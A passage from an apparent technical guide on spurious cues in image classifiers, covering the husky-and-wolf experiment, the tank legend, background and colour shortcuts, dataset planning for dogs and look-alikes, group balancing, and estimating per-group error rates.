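In the snow sample, dogs and wolves are equally common, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a picture is labelled dog or wolf. Knowing the background removes 0.53 bits of that uncertainty, and knowing the animal's build removes 0.19 bits. When half the dogs and half the wolves are pictured in snow, knowing the background removes none.

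### The husky and wolf experiment

The best-known example of a spurious cue comes from an experiment on people. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested whether explanations of a classifier's answers would help people notice that the classifier was bad, and they state that they trained it badly "intentionally" for this purpose.

The researchers picked 20 training photographs by hand, so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, the same simple kind of model as the one with muzzle and ear weights. Its features came from an early layer of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained. On 60 further photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and a husky if there was not, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

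The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were correct. The classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with an explanation showing which parts of each picture had most influenced the classifier's answer, and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the responses and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a feature the classifier might be using.

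| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Before seeing the explanations, fewer than half of these students mentioned the snow, even though both errors they saw pointed to it. Over a third were willing to trust the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. The study also had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, so part of the change may have come from looking at the photographs a second time.

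The researchers deliberately chose twenty photographs in which snow perfectly separated the wolves from the huskies, but many people retell the experiment as an accident in which they built a wolf detector and discovered too late that it detected snow. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on a similar story, quotes a 2017 article that makes this mistake and corrects it using the original paper. The experiment shows that a classifier can separate wolves from huskies by snow alone, and that trained people may overlook this. It doesn't show how often the problem arises when nobody arranges it, because a perfect split is an extreme case.

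### The tank detector that nobody can trace

The same problem appears in an older story. In a common version, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. The network classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but then did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

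Readers of an online discussion, *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, looked for the source of the story and found nothing in print before 1992. The essay on the legend found it in a 1991 television documentary, and quotes people who remembered hearing it in 1990 and hearing a version with pigeons instead of the network in 1984. The versions it collects cite no report of the experiment, and they differ on the decade, the country, the kind of tank and the cue, which may be clouds, shadows, the time of day or the way someone developed the film.

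The story may have begun with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 he recalled hearing a talk, about half a century earlier, on a network for detecting tanks, and suggesting from the audience that it was only separating bright pictures from dim ones. Researchers did work on detecting tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s, but one of them, Laveen Kanal, later wrote that the method had worked well. The Army classified their final reports, so Fredkin's suggestion would have had no public answer.

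The same essay argues more broadly that people exaggerate the danger. Engineers now commonly adjust the brightness of training pictures at random and start from networks pretrained on large, varied collections, so a network that measured only brightness would be unlikely to reach users. The essay also cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, in which a car classifier's score fell from 57% to 36% when they moved it from one collection to another, a large drop but far from total failure. The argument is reasonable for brightness, but randomly brightening a photograph does not remove the snow from it, and the Spawrious experiments also began with pretrained networks.

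### Four breeds on six backgrounds

Lynch and colleagues built the Spawrious dataset to measure how much a classifier depends on background when the experimenter controls which breeds appear against which backgrounds. It has about 152,000 pictures of bulldogs, dachshunds, Labradors and corgis against beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow backgrounds. They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions, and used a captioning model to help remove pictures without a dog.

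In the one-to-one sets, each breed has its own background in training. In the hard version, for example, 97% of the Labradors in one part of the training data and 87% in another stand in snow. The rest are on a beach, as are a few dogs of every other breed. The test pictures then put each breed somewhere new, with all the dachshunds in snow and all the bulldogs on mountains, which were the dachshunds' background in training.

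The many-to-many sets link pairs of breeds with pairs of backgrounds. In the hard version, the bulldogs and dachshunds in the training data appear only on beaches and in snow, and the Labradors and corgis only on mountains and in deserts. A classifier can therefore use the background to narrow the answer to two breeds, but it needs the dog's body to tell them apart. In the test pictures, the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds.

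Lynch and colleagues compared standard training with five methods meant to make classifiers less sensitive to such changes. The results below are for ResNet50, a widely used image network that they pretrained on ImageNet. All six methods scored 98–99% on new pictures with the same backgrounds as in training.

| Test set | Standard training | Best of the other five methods |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 77.5% | 89.7% |
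| One-to-one, medium | 76.6% | 81.1% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.3% | 80.4% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 53.1% | 67.8% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 58.7% | 68.9% |

No method reached 70% on the hard many-to-many set. The errors matched the backgrounds. On the hard one-to-one set, the most common error was labelling a dachshund a Labrador, and the test dachshunds were shown in snow, as the Labradors had been in training. Every breed had the same number of pictures, so an excess of Labradors cannot explain this error.

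Still, a classifier that went entirely by background would have scored zero on the many-to-many test, because every background there belonged to the wrong pair. The network scored 58.7%, so it was clearly using the dogs' bodies as well. Lynch and colleagues also chose the combinations of breed and background partly by how badly standard training did on them, which explains some of the drop. The figures therefore show how severe the problem can be rather than how severe it usually is. No training picture showed a bulldog on a mountain, so the test also involves some attribute generalization.

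### When the cue is on the animal

Cutting out the background would remove snow, but a cue can also be part of the animal, such as its colour. Kim and colleagues sorted a public collection of 25,000 photographs of dogs and cats by colour. One training set had 10,047 photographs, all of bright dogs or dark cats. Another had 6,738, all of dark dogs or bright cats. They left out animals that were hard to classify as bright or dark, such as Dalmatians. They trained a network, again pretrained on ImageNet, on one set and tested it on the other, where the colours were reversed.

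| Training set | Accuracy with colours reversed | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Bright dogs, dark cats | 75.0% | 92.5% |
| Dark dogs, bright cats | 66.5% | 85.2% |

The ordinary photographs had no public labels, so Kim and colleagues treated the predictions of another network, trained on all 25,000 photographs, as correct. The right-hand column therefore measures agreement with that network. People had labelled the reversed sets, and the network trained on bright dogs misclassified a quarter of the animals in them. It would have misclassified all of them if it had used colour alone, so it relied partly on colour, as with Spawrious.

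Converting every picture to greyscale raised the accuracy on reversed colours to 83.7% and 71.9%, but it did not solve the problem, because a white dog is still brighter than a black cat in greyscale. To remove a cue, an engineer has to know exactly what it is, and here it was brightness more than hue.

Average accuracy can hide the problem. A network fine-tuned without any dark dogs still scored 92.5% on the ordinary photographs, because they included enough bright dogs and dark cats to make up for its errors on the rest. A dog classifier could develop a similar bias if every grey, thick-coated animal in its training sample were a wolf. It could then reject a husky for its coat, even in a studio photograph with no background.

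### Cues in current models

Most of these experiments trained a small classifier on a sample that someone had skewed on purpose. Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words, learn from enormous collections that nobody arranged in this way. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, tested whether they depend on such cues anyway. For each object, GPT-4 proposed things that often appear near it, such as a road near a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranked photographs by how clearly those things appeared in them. Finally, the researchers asked the model under test whether it could see the object in the photographs at the top and bottom of the ranking. They measured two differences:

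recognition gap = P(yes | object, cue) − P(yes | object, no cue)

false-detection gap = P(yes | no object, cue) − P(yes | no object, no cue)

A large recognition gap means more false rejections when the cue is missing, and a large false-detection gap means more false acceptances when the cue appears without the object. Hosseini and colleagues found both. Llama-3.2, a model from Meta, recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in a street scene as in a random picture. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects when the cue was present and 67.6% when it was not, and cues raised its rate of false detections 26-fold. The researchers used the most influential cue they found for each object, so these results show bad cases rather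 than typical photographs.

Yang, Lee and colleagues started from a model's errors and looked for the cues behind them. GPT-4o had answered 11,225 of 55,911 questions about pictures wrongly. It attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious cues, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of those, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, and kept the question only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. That left 124 questions, each with its own cue. In one, an umbrella leads the model to answer that it is raining although the sun is visible.

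All 15 models tested did worse on the original 124 pictures than random guessing, which would score 40.7%. The best reached 37.9%, and OpenAI's o3 reached 29.0%. These scores exaggerate the models' weakness, because the pictures come from a set that GPT-4o had already got wrong. The generated pictures with cues are a fairer test, though the selection still favours cues that mislead. On those, o3 scored 50.0%, against 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The 124 confirmed cases are about 1% of GPT-4o's errors, which gives some idea of how common the problem is, although such strict filtering will have missed some cases.

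The two studies differ on whether a warning helps. Hosseini and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they told models about the cue. Yang, Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list possible misleading features before answering, and its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, a large gain that only brought it level with guessing. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, except for Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model from 2026 in which Hosseini and colleagues also found significant reliance on cues. Neither study tested the strongest models now available.

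Other work from 2026 indicates that the problem persists. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces reliance on backgrounds to training data in which certain objects and scenes often occur together, and notes that models may keep relying on the scene when the object is unclear or absent. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied image search, where a model ranks pictures by how well they match a word. They compared how often a feature appears in the top results with how often it appears in the whole collection. When they searched a collection of faces for "person", the share of smiling faces was 12.3 percentage points higher in one model's top results than in the whole collection, even though smiling is irrelevant to whether someone is a person.

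Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied how an image classifier processes a cue by running each picture through the network with and without it. At successive layers, they replaced the first run's activations at the cue's location with those from the second. This removed most of the cue's effect on the answer in early layers but little in later ones, because by then the information had spread to other parts of the network. For a husky in snow, this would mean that erasing the snow from the photograph works, but that erasing the same region in a late layer may have little effect.

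Background does not explain every confusion. *Concept Regions Matter* tested 18 versions of CLIP and found cases such as a water ouzel, a bird of fast streams, that the model identified from the water around it. But most failures were confusions between similar things, such as a jaguar that the model labelled a cheetah even though it was relying on the animal and not the scenery. A current model that labels a husky a wolf may likewise have relied on the husky's body, in which case removing the snow would not correct the error.

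## Planning a sample that covers the class and its look-alikes

A dog classifier makes fewer errors on unusual dogs and on wolves if its engineer decides what the sample needs before she collects it. She defines the class, lists what varies among the photographs the classifier will receive, and checks what her source lacks. She then chooses counterexamples and decides how many photographs to collect for each group. A group is a set of examples that share a label and an attribute, such as dogs photographed in snow. Cappi and colleagues recommend writing a rigorous specification before collection starts and checking the finished dataset against it.

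### Deciding what counts as a dog

Some animals don't fit clearly under "dog" or "not dog". A wolfdog has recent dog and wolf ancestors, and taxonomists disagree about whether the dingo is a dog, a kind of wolf or a separate species. The engineer can decide how to label such animals by considering what the classifier is for. An app that helps people find lost pets should accept a wolfdog, since someone may have lost one. For a camera that warns sheep farmers about predators, "not dog" may be the safer label. If she doesn't decide, labellers will disagree, and training will pull these animals' scores towards the middle.

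The definition also has to work on photographs. "Less than a quarter wolf by ancestry" is precise, but nobody can judge it from a picture. Breeders' records could supply the labels, but if the animals on both sides of that threshold look the same, the classifier still cannot separate them and would do better to decline to classify them.

She also needs rules for toy dogs, dog statues, and photographs that show a dog beside another animal. *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2023) reports that 1.4% of ImageNet's photographs of wild animals showed an artificial animal and 4.5% showed more than one species.

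Vague definitions lead to wrong labels, as Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) describe in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. ImageNet's makers collected pictures from the web, gave them preliminary labels, then paid workers to confirm that each picture showed the named object. The workers saw a short definition and a Wikipedia link, but no list of similar classes. The definition of "tiger cat" was "a cat having a striped coat", and the class ended up with South American wild cats and many tigers in it. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, on the class's training pictures, it labelled 57.2% "tabby", 23.8% "tiger" and only 6.9% "tiger cat". Labellers would probably catch more mistakes if they were asked to choose between "dog", "wolf", "coyote" and "unsure" than if they were asked to confirm "dog".

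### The audit of ImageNet's wild animals

Luccioni and Rolnick recruited 20 experts to check 13,450 photographs in 269 classes from ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. The experts judged 12.3% of the labels wrong, including at least 90% in each of five classes. When several experts judged the same photograph, the majority decided, and a tie meant the label counted as correct, so the true error rate may be somewhat higher. The check cost nearly $10,000, less than a dollar per photograph.

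Many of the errors had a pattern. The kit fox is a species of the American deserts, but "kit" also means any young fox, and 92% of the photographs in the kit fox class showed young foxes of other species. The black-footed ferret is endangered and active at night, so few people photograph it. All but one or two of the 50 photographs in its class showed something else, nearly always a pet ferret indoors.

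The audit left out domestic breeds and has no separate figure for wolves or wild dogs. It did cover ImageNet's wolves, but the kit fox is the only member of the dog family among the ten classes with the highest error rates. The tenth class had 60% of its labels wrong, so the error rate for wolves is at most 60%, which is a very loose limit.

Correct labels did not guarantee variety. Every photograph in the class "jay" showed a jay, but 62% showed the blue jay, one of 49 jay species and native to North America. Of the species in the 25 bird classes that name a single species, 60% occur in the United States, which has only 8.4% of the world's bird species. Similarly, a collection of dog photographs could be labeled correctly and still show mostly Labradors.

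### Listing what varies and finding what is missing

For dogs, the list of attributes would include breed, age, coat, pose, camera, place and season. Cappi and colleagues suggest others that apply to most images, such as brightness, weather, viewing angle, distance and whether something hides part of the object. They also advise collecting data with equipment as similar as possible to what the system will use in operation. If the classifier will run on a wildlife camera, for example, photographs from owners' phones are a poor substitute for the camera's grey night images.

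The engineer can find out what her source lacks by taking a few hundred photographs from it at random, noting the attributes of each, and counting the attributes by label. Cappi and colleagues illustrate such gaps with a small collection in which every cat is indoors, idle and next to a food bowl, and every dog is outdoors against a green background. A table of animal by place would have zeros for outdoor cats and indoor dogs.

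A small random sample can miss a kind of image that the source contains. If 300 random photographs include no dog in snow, such dogs could still make up about 1% of the source. The count also doesn't measure the population of use, so the engineer needs separate information about it, such as a week of pictures from the place where the classifier will run.

### Too many combinations to cover

Suppose the engineer distinguishes 20 breeds, 3 ages, 2 coats (clipped and full), 4 poses, 3 cameras, 5 places and 4 seasons. The number of combinations is

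20 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 28,800

Ten photographs of each would total 288,000, about 14 times the size of Stanford Dogs, before she added any wolves. One more attribute with two values would double that number.

She can drop combinations that never occur and cover pairs of values instead of full combinations. The most important pairs combine a label with an attribute value, because a spurious cue is an association between the two. Apart from breed, the attributes above have 21 values, so pairing each one with both dogs and wolves gives only about 40 groups. These include dogs in snow and wolves on grass, which were scarce in the earlier example.

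The next step is to cover pairs of values, such as each breed in each place. There are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs of breed and place, and a well-chosen set of 100 photographs can contain them all, along with every other pair of values on the list. Training needs many more than one photograph per pair, but 50 such sets total only 5,000 photographs. The plan fails when an error depends on three attributes at once, as it might for a black puppy on a night camera. The engineer should add such combinations separately if they are common in use or if errors on them are serious.

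An experiment with birds gives some support for spreading an attribute across many kinds of animal. *Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing training photographs that favours visual features that are rare in the photographs already chosen, provided that similar photographs share them. In one test, the method was used to choose a tenth of 23,929 training photographs of North American birds, about 160 of which featured a human hand. The method's tenth included 60 photographs with hands, showing 50 kinds of bird, while a random tenth included 20, showing 20 kinds. Accuracy on test photographs with hands was 51.4% after training on the method's tenth and 28.6% after training on the random tenth. The two selections also differed in many other ways, so the hands may not account for the whole gain.

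### Choosing look-alikes

The right counterexamples depend on where the classifier will run. They should include wolves and foxes if it will run in the Italian mountains, and coyotes if it will run in a Californian suburb. How much a look-alike matters depends on how often it turns up, how often the classifier accepts it and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose a classifier accepts 70% of wolves and 5% of foxes, and that 1,000 photographs include 10 wolves and 400 foxes. It will accept 7 wolves and 20 foxes. The foxes matter more unless accepting a wolf is at least about three times as harmful as accepting a fox.

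An engineer may not think of every look-alike. She can find others by running an early version of the classifier on photographs from the place where it will be used and checking which other animals it accepts as dogs with the highest scores.

Photographs labelled "wolf" need checking too. A web search for wolves may return huskies and malamutes, much as searches for the black-footed ferret seem to have returned pet ferrets. If those pictures enter the sample as "not dog", the classifier will learn to reject the dogs that most resemble wolves. Zoos and field researchers are more reliable sources, but their photographs can introduce a spurious cue. If all the wolves and none of the dogs are behind fences, the classifier may learn to detect fences. The remedy is to collect photographs of both animals taken in the same settings and with the same kinds of camera.

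Cleaning a collection can remove look-alikes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) uses a version of ImageNet with corrected labels, which keeps 625 of the 1,000 classes. This version leaves out most wildlife but includes about 120 dog breeds. An engineer who chose it for its better labels could end up with plenty of dogs and few or no wolves.

### How many photographs of each group

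With a fixed budget, more photographs of one group mean fewer of another. Suppose rare breeds make up 10% of the dogs a classifier will be given, and the engineer can afford 1,000 photographs of dogs. For simplicity, suppose the error rate on each group is 10 divided by the number of photographs of that group.

| Choice | Common breeds | Rare breeds | Error on common | Error on rare | Average error in use |
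|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shares as in use | 900 | 100 | 1.1% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| Equal numbers | 500 | 500 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Lowest average error | 750 | 250 | 1.3% | 4.0% | 1.6% |

A random sample of the population the classifier will be used on has roughly the shares in the first row. It also picks up attributes that the engineer forgot to list, which quotas can't do, and it works well for estimating average accuracy. But it supplies few examples of rare groups, as Suresh and Guttag noted.

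Taking the same number of photographs from each group keeps small groups from being underrepresented, and the engineer doesn't need to know how common or how difficult to classify each group is. But 1,000 photographs split among 40 groups leave only 25 for each. If one group is very rare, matching its number can also mean discarding most of the photographs of the others. And a classifier trained on equal numbers of dogs and wolves will give "wolf" too high a probability where wolves are scarce.

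The third row comes from a formula by Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*. They model the error on a group g as

error_g ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

where n_g is the number of examples from the group and n the number from all groups. The first term falls as the group's own examples increase, the second falls with examples of any kind, and δ_g is error that more data won't remove. The exponents p and q set how quickly the two terms fall. If γ_g is the group's share of the population, the share of the sample that gives the lowest average error is

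α_g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / Σ (γ_h σ_h²)^(1/(p+1))

where the sum runs over all groups h. In the example, p is 1 and σ² is 10 for both groups, so the best share for rare breeds is √0.1 / (√0.1 + √0.9) = 25%. More generally, when groups are equally hard to learn, those with a below-average share of the population should get at least that share of the sample, even if only average accuracy matters. Rolf and colleagues trace this kind of question back at least to Jerzy Neyman's work on surveys in 1934.

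If σ² were four times as high for rare breeds, their best share would rise to 40%. It would also be 40% if they were no harder but each error on them counted four times as much, because the weight given to errors multiplies γ in the same way.

Nobody knows σ and p in advance. Rolf and colleagues estimated them from a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half from each of two genres, and chose the mix with the lowest predicted error on the worse genre. On average, this did better on the worse genre than using equal numbers or population shares. But over ten repetitions with different pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a new sample of 40,000 ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A pilot can suggest which group needs more examples, but its estimate of exactly how many is unreliable.

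### How much the mix matters

Average accuracy often changes little over a wide range of mixes. Rolf and colleagues varied the shares of two groups in five datasets while keeping the total number of examples fixed. In a dataset of animals and vehicles, the average error rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training data. Between those shares it was nearly flat, although the error on each group could change considerably. Weighting scarce examples more heavily in training recovered only some of the accuracy lost to a poor mix.

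Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, tested whether perfect balance is necessary. They used four collections, each with four groups formed by two labels and two values of another attribute, like dogs and wolves on grass and in snow. On each collection, they trained models with 343 different mixes and measured accuracy averaged equally over the groups. Many unbalanced mixes did about as well as 25% of each group, and some did better. Similarly, in their theoretical model, the balanced mix has an accuracy of 92.1%, and the best tenth of all mixes have at least 91.8%. The balanced mix is in that tenth, so it is still a sensible default when photographs of every group are easy to get.

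The same model can be used to choose which groups to add to next, based on how easily a network can tell the labels and the other attribute apart. Starting from three unbalanced mixes, Pan and colleagues found that choosing groups this way raised accuracy faster than moving straight towards balance. They picked those mixes because their theory predicted a large difference there, so the usual gain is probably smaller. The calculation also becomes much harder with more attributes, and a dog classifier involves many.

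Balance hardly matters for some attributes. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* that a chest X-ray classifier did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. But a skin-image classifier was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source.

Alloula and colleagues explain this by the features that a network passes to its last layer. If puppies and adult dogs have similar features, what the last layer learns from adults also works for puppies. They measure the separation between two groups on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means their distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. They prove that if the separation between the groups within each label is at most ε and only the last layer is retrained, changing the mix of groups can alter the accuracy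 on a group by no more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. With ε = 0.02 and no change in overall accuracy, the limit is 4 percentage points.

An engineer could use a pretrained model to measure this separation for coats, places and cameras, then spend her budget on the attributes where it is largest. In two large X-ray models, balancing the type of view or procedure raised accuracy by two or three points, while balancing sex or race did little, as predicted from the measured separations. The method needs photographs of each group, and its estimates are unreliable when there are only a few dozen, so it works worst for the rarest groups.

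Which photographs the engineer picks within a group also matters. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a collection where most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. They trained a classifier on a tenth of the collection and measured its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately.

| Selection | Birds against the unusual background | Worst-group accuracy |
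|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 52.3% |
| Random, with fixed group quotas | 18.8% | 63.7% |
| Easy examples, same quotas | 18.8% | 64.0% |
| Difficult examples, same quotas | 18.8% | 52.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 18.8% | 68.6% |

The quotas copied the mix that the researchers' method had chosen, so the groups were still far from equal. Changing the mix alone raised worst-group accuracy by 11.4 points, but choosing difficult photographs cancelled the whole gain. Choosing photographs only for their rare features did not work either. On the North American birds, a tenth chosen this way gave 33.1% accuracy, compared with 35.6% for a random tenth and 42.9% for the full method. These figures are for small samples, where each photograph matters more. They suggest that an engineer who can add only a few dogs in snow should start with clear, ordinary pictures of them.

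### Recording how the data were collected

The engineer will need to know later where each photograph came from, for example if she discovers that one website labelled its malamutes as wolves. Cappi and colleagues recommend keeping the original data from each source separately, recording every transformation, and logging who changed what and why. The engineer should be able to restore or regenerate any data used to train or test a model. Some systems that classify people are also subject to legal duties concerning training data.

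For a dog classifier, a useful record would give each photograph's source, date, place, camera, label and labeller, and the version of the class definition in use at the time. An identifier for each animal helps the engineer avoid putting pictures of the same dog in both the training and test sets. The record should also list the groups that the engineer looked for and couldn't find, so that someone who later wants to use the classifier in Australia can see, for example, that it wasn't trained on any dingoes.

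Even a complete record goes out of date. A new camera, a newly popular breed or the return of wolves to a region can make a sample unrepresentative without any change to its photographs. Cappi and colleagues say that representative data must keep matching the conditions of use, and they leave this check to whoever runs the system.

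## Measuring errors by breed, look-alike and setting

A carefully planned sample can still have gaps, and a test set taken from it will have the same gaps. To find them, an engineer needs separate test photographs drawn from the population the classifier will be used on, with enough of each rare breed and look-alike to measure the errors on each. She can then report how often the classifier rejects each breed and accepts each look-alike, along with its overall accuracy. Audits of face recognition also report error rates by group.

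### Building the test

If a dog classifier will run on wildlife cameras, its test photographs should come from cameras that supplied none of the training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) calls handling new settings "domain generalization" and typically measures it by the average error. It uses "subpopulation shift" for cases where every group occurs in training but in different proportions than in the test data, and measures those by the error on the worst-performing group. A dog classifier needs both measurements because it will be used in unfamiliar places and on uncommon breeds.

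The same photograph can appear in more than one collection, so the engineer also has to check for overlap between the test and training images. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Paul Fergus compared classifiers on photographs from a British citizen-science project and found that 1,039 of his 21,640 candidate test images were already in his training archive. He removed every burst of photographs that contained one of these duplicates, which left 20,212 images.

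Wrong labels in a test set make correct answers look like errors or errors look like correct answers. Look-alikes are the hardest animals to label. *Error rates in wildlife image classification* (Gooliaff and Hodges, 2019) reports that experts were inconsistent when classifying photographs of bobcats and Canada lynx, and advises extra precautions wherever similar species share a range. For wolves and dogs, two experts could label each photograph independently and a third could settle disagreements.

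Discarding the disputed photographs would make the test too easy. Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, instead took an expert's label as the correct answer and sorted the test photographs by how much volunteers had disagreed about them. They measured disagreement with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of volunteers who chose species i. H is 0 if all 12 volunteers choose "wolf", 0.41 if one chooses "dog" instead, and 1 if they split evenly between the two. An engineer can then report accuracy on easy and difficult photographs separately.

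She also has to decide in advance what counts as a correct answer. Fergus tested DeepFaune, a French classifier of European wildlife, which labels both red and grey squirrels "squirrel". Its accuracy was 56.5% when he required the exact British species and 91.4% when he accepted DeepFaune's own broader labels. If a tool labels a wolf "dog family", she likewise has to decide whether to count that as correct.

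### How many photographs a group needs

A perfect score on a few photographs says little about a breed. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent photographs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

| Photographs, all classified correctly | Highest plausible error rate |
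|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If a breed makes up 2% of the photographs the classifier will be used on, a random test of 1,000 will include about 20 of that breed. Even if the classifier gets all 20 right, its error rate on the breed could be as high as 13.9%. Showing that the rate is at most 1% takes about 300 photographs of the breed if the classifier makes no errors, and about 475 if it makes one. A random test would need about 15,000 photographs to include 300 of the breed, so it is usually easier to add photographs of that breed deliberately.

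The formula assumes independent photographs, but wildlife cameras often take several each time an animal passes. Suppose that 300 photographs of wolves show only 10 animals, 30 times each. If r is the correlation between errors on photographs of the same animal and m is the number of photographs per animal, the test is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent photographs. With r = 0.5, that is 300/15.5, or about 19, so the limit is back near 14%. The engineer should plan her test by counting animals and cameras, with photographs as a secondary matter.

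For the same reason, a margin of error should come from resampling whole cameras or contributors. A computer draws cameras at random, with repeats allowed, and calculates the accuracy on their photographs. It does this thousands of times, and the margin of error is based on how much the accuracy varies. Fergus found a 2.6-point difference between DeepFaune and his own classifier. Despite the 20,212 images in the test, the difference was not statistically significant when he resampled by contributor.

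### When the worst group is small

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst, so good results on common groups can't hide bad ones on rare groups. Koh and colleagues describe a model that identifies land use from satellite images. It was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so its worst-region accuracy is 32.8%.

With small groups, however, the lowest score may only reflect bad luck. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on each of 40 groups, and the test has 20 photographs of each. There is an 83% chance that at least one group will score 75% or lower. An engineer who trusted that score would try to fix a group that was no worse than the others. With 300 photographs per group, the lowest score would usually be around 86%.

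The test can also miss a group's errors by chance. If the classifier misclassifies 10% of a breed, it still has a 12% chance of getting all 20 test photographs right. A group with no test photographs cannot lower the score, so the measure misses any group that nobody thought to list.

The result also depends on how the engineer defines the groups. If she divides "wolves" into wolves by day and wolves at night, worst-group accuracy can only stay the same or fall. Two classifiers are comparable on this measure only if the groups and the test photographs are the same.

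She should therefore give the number of photographs and a margin of error for each group. If one group scores much worse than the rest, she can collect new photographs of it and score the classifier on those alone, because chance, as well as real difficulty, probably lowered the first score. Naming the worst breed and the worst look-alike separately also helps, because a lost-pet app that rejects 30% of Pulis has a different problem from one that accepts 30% of coyotes, although worst-group accuracy is 70% for both.

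### Estimating accuracy in use from an enriched test

Adding rare breeds and wolves to a test makes its raw accuracy meaningless as a forecast. The engineer can correct this by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the population of use:

accuracy in use = Σ share_g × accuracy_g

The table applies this to an enriched test of a classifier with the same error rates as in the earlier 1,000-photograph example. The shares are for two invented places, a valley and a forest.

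| Group | Test photographs | Correct | Share in the valley | Share in the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs of common breeds | 300 | 294 (98%) | 70% | 40% |
| Dogs of rare breeds | 300 | 180 (60%) | 10% | 5% |
| Wolves | 300 | 90 (30%) | 5% | 25% |
| Other animals | 300 | 294 (98%) | 15% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | | 71.5% | 90.8% | 79.1% |

Reweighting gives a score of 90.8% for the valley and 79.1% for the forest, so the raw score of 71.5% is too low for both. The engineer can also estimate the score for a third place without new test photographs, if the animals within each group look much the same there.

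Precision, the share of animals labelled "dog" that are dogs, also depends on the mix of animals. It is 95.2% in the valley but only 70.0% in the forest, although the classifier accepts 70% of wolves in both. False-rejection and false-acceptance rates for each group therefore transfer more easily from one place to another than precision does.

Enriching the test doesn't have to make the overall estimate less certain. For the valley, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a random test of 1,200 photographs, where the number of difficult animals would vary by chance. The first figure assumes the engineer knows the shares exactly. If she estimated them from 200 random photographs and 10 showed wolves, the true share of wolves could be from about 2% to 9%.

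Weighting also cannot correct for unrepresentative photographs within a group. If all 300 wolves come from zoos, the test measures accuracy on zoo wolves, and the formula will multiply that accuracy by the share of wild wolves.

### When a classifier chose the test cases

Labelling is expensive, so people often check only the photographs that a classifier has accepted. This distorts the measured error rates. Suppose a classifier accepts every photograph with a score of at least 0.5 and gives 100 dogs and 100 other animals the following scores.

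| Score | Dogs | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 80 | 10 |
| From 0.2 to below 0.5 | 8 | 15 |
| Below 0.2 | 12 | 75 |

The classifier rejects 20% of the dogs and accepts 10% of the other animals. If the engineer labels only the photographs that scored at least 0.2, she will underestimate the first error rate and overestimate the second. She will find 8 false rejections among 88 dogs, or 9%, because the 12 dogs with the lowest scores, all wrongly rejected, are missing. She will also find 10 false acceptances among 25 other animals, or 40%, because the 75 animals that were easiest to reject are missing.

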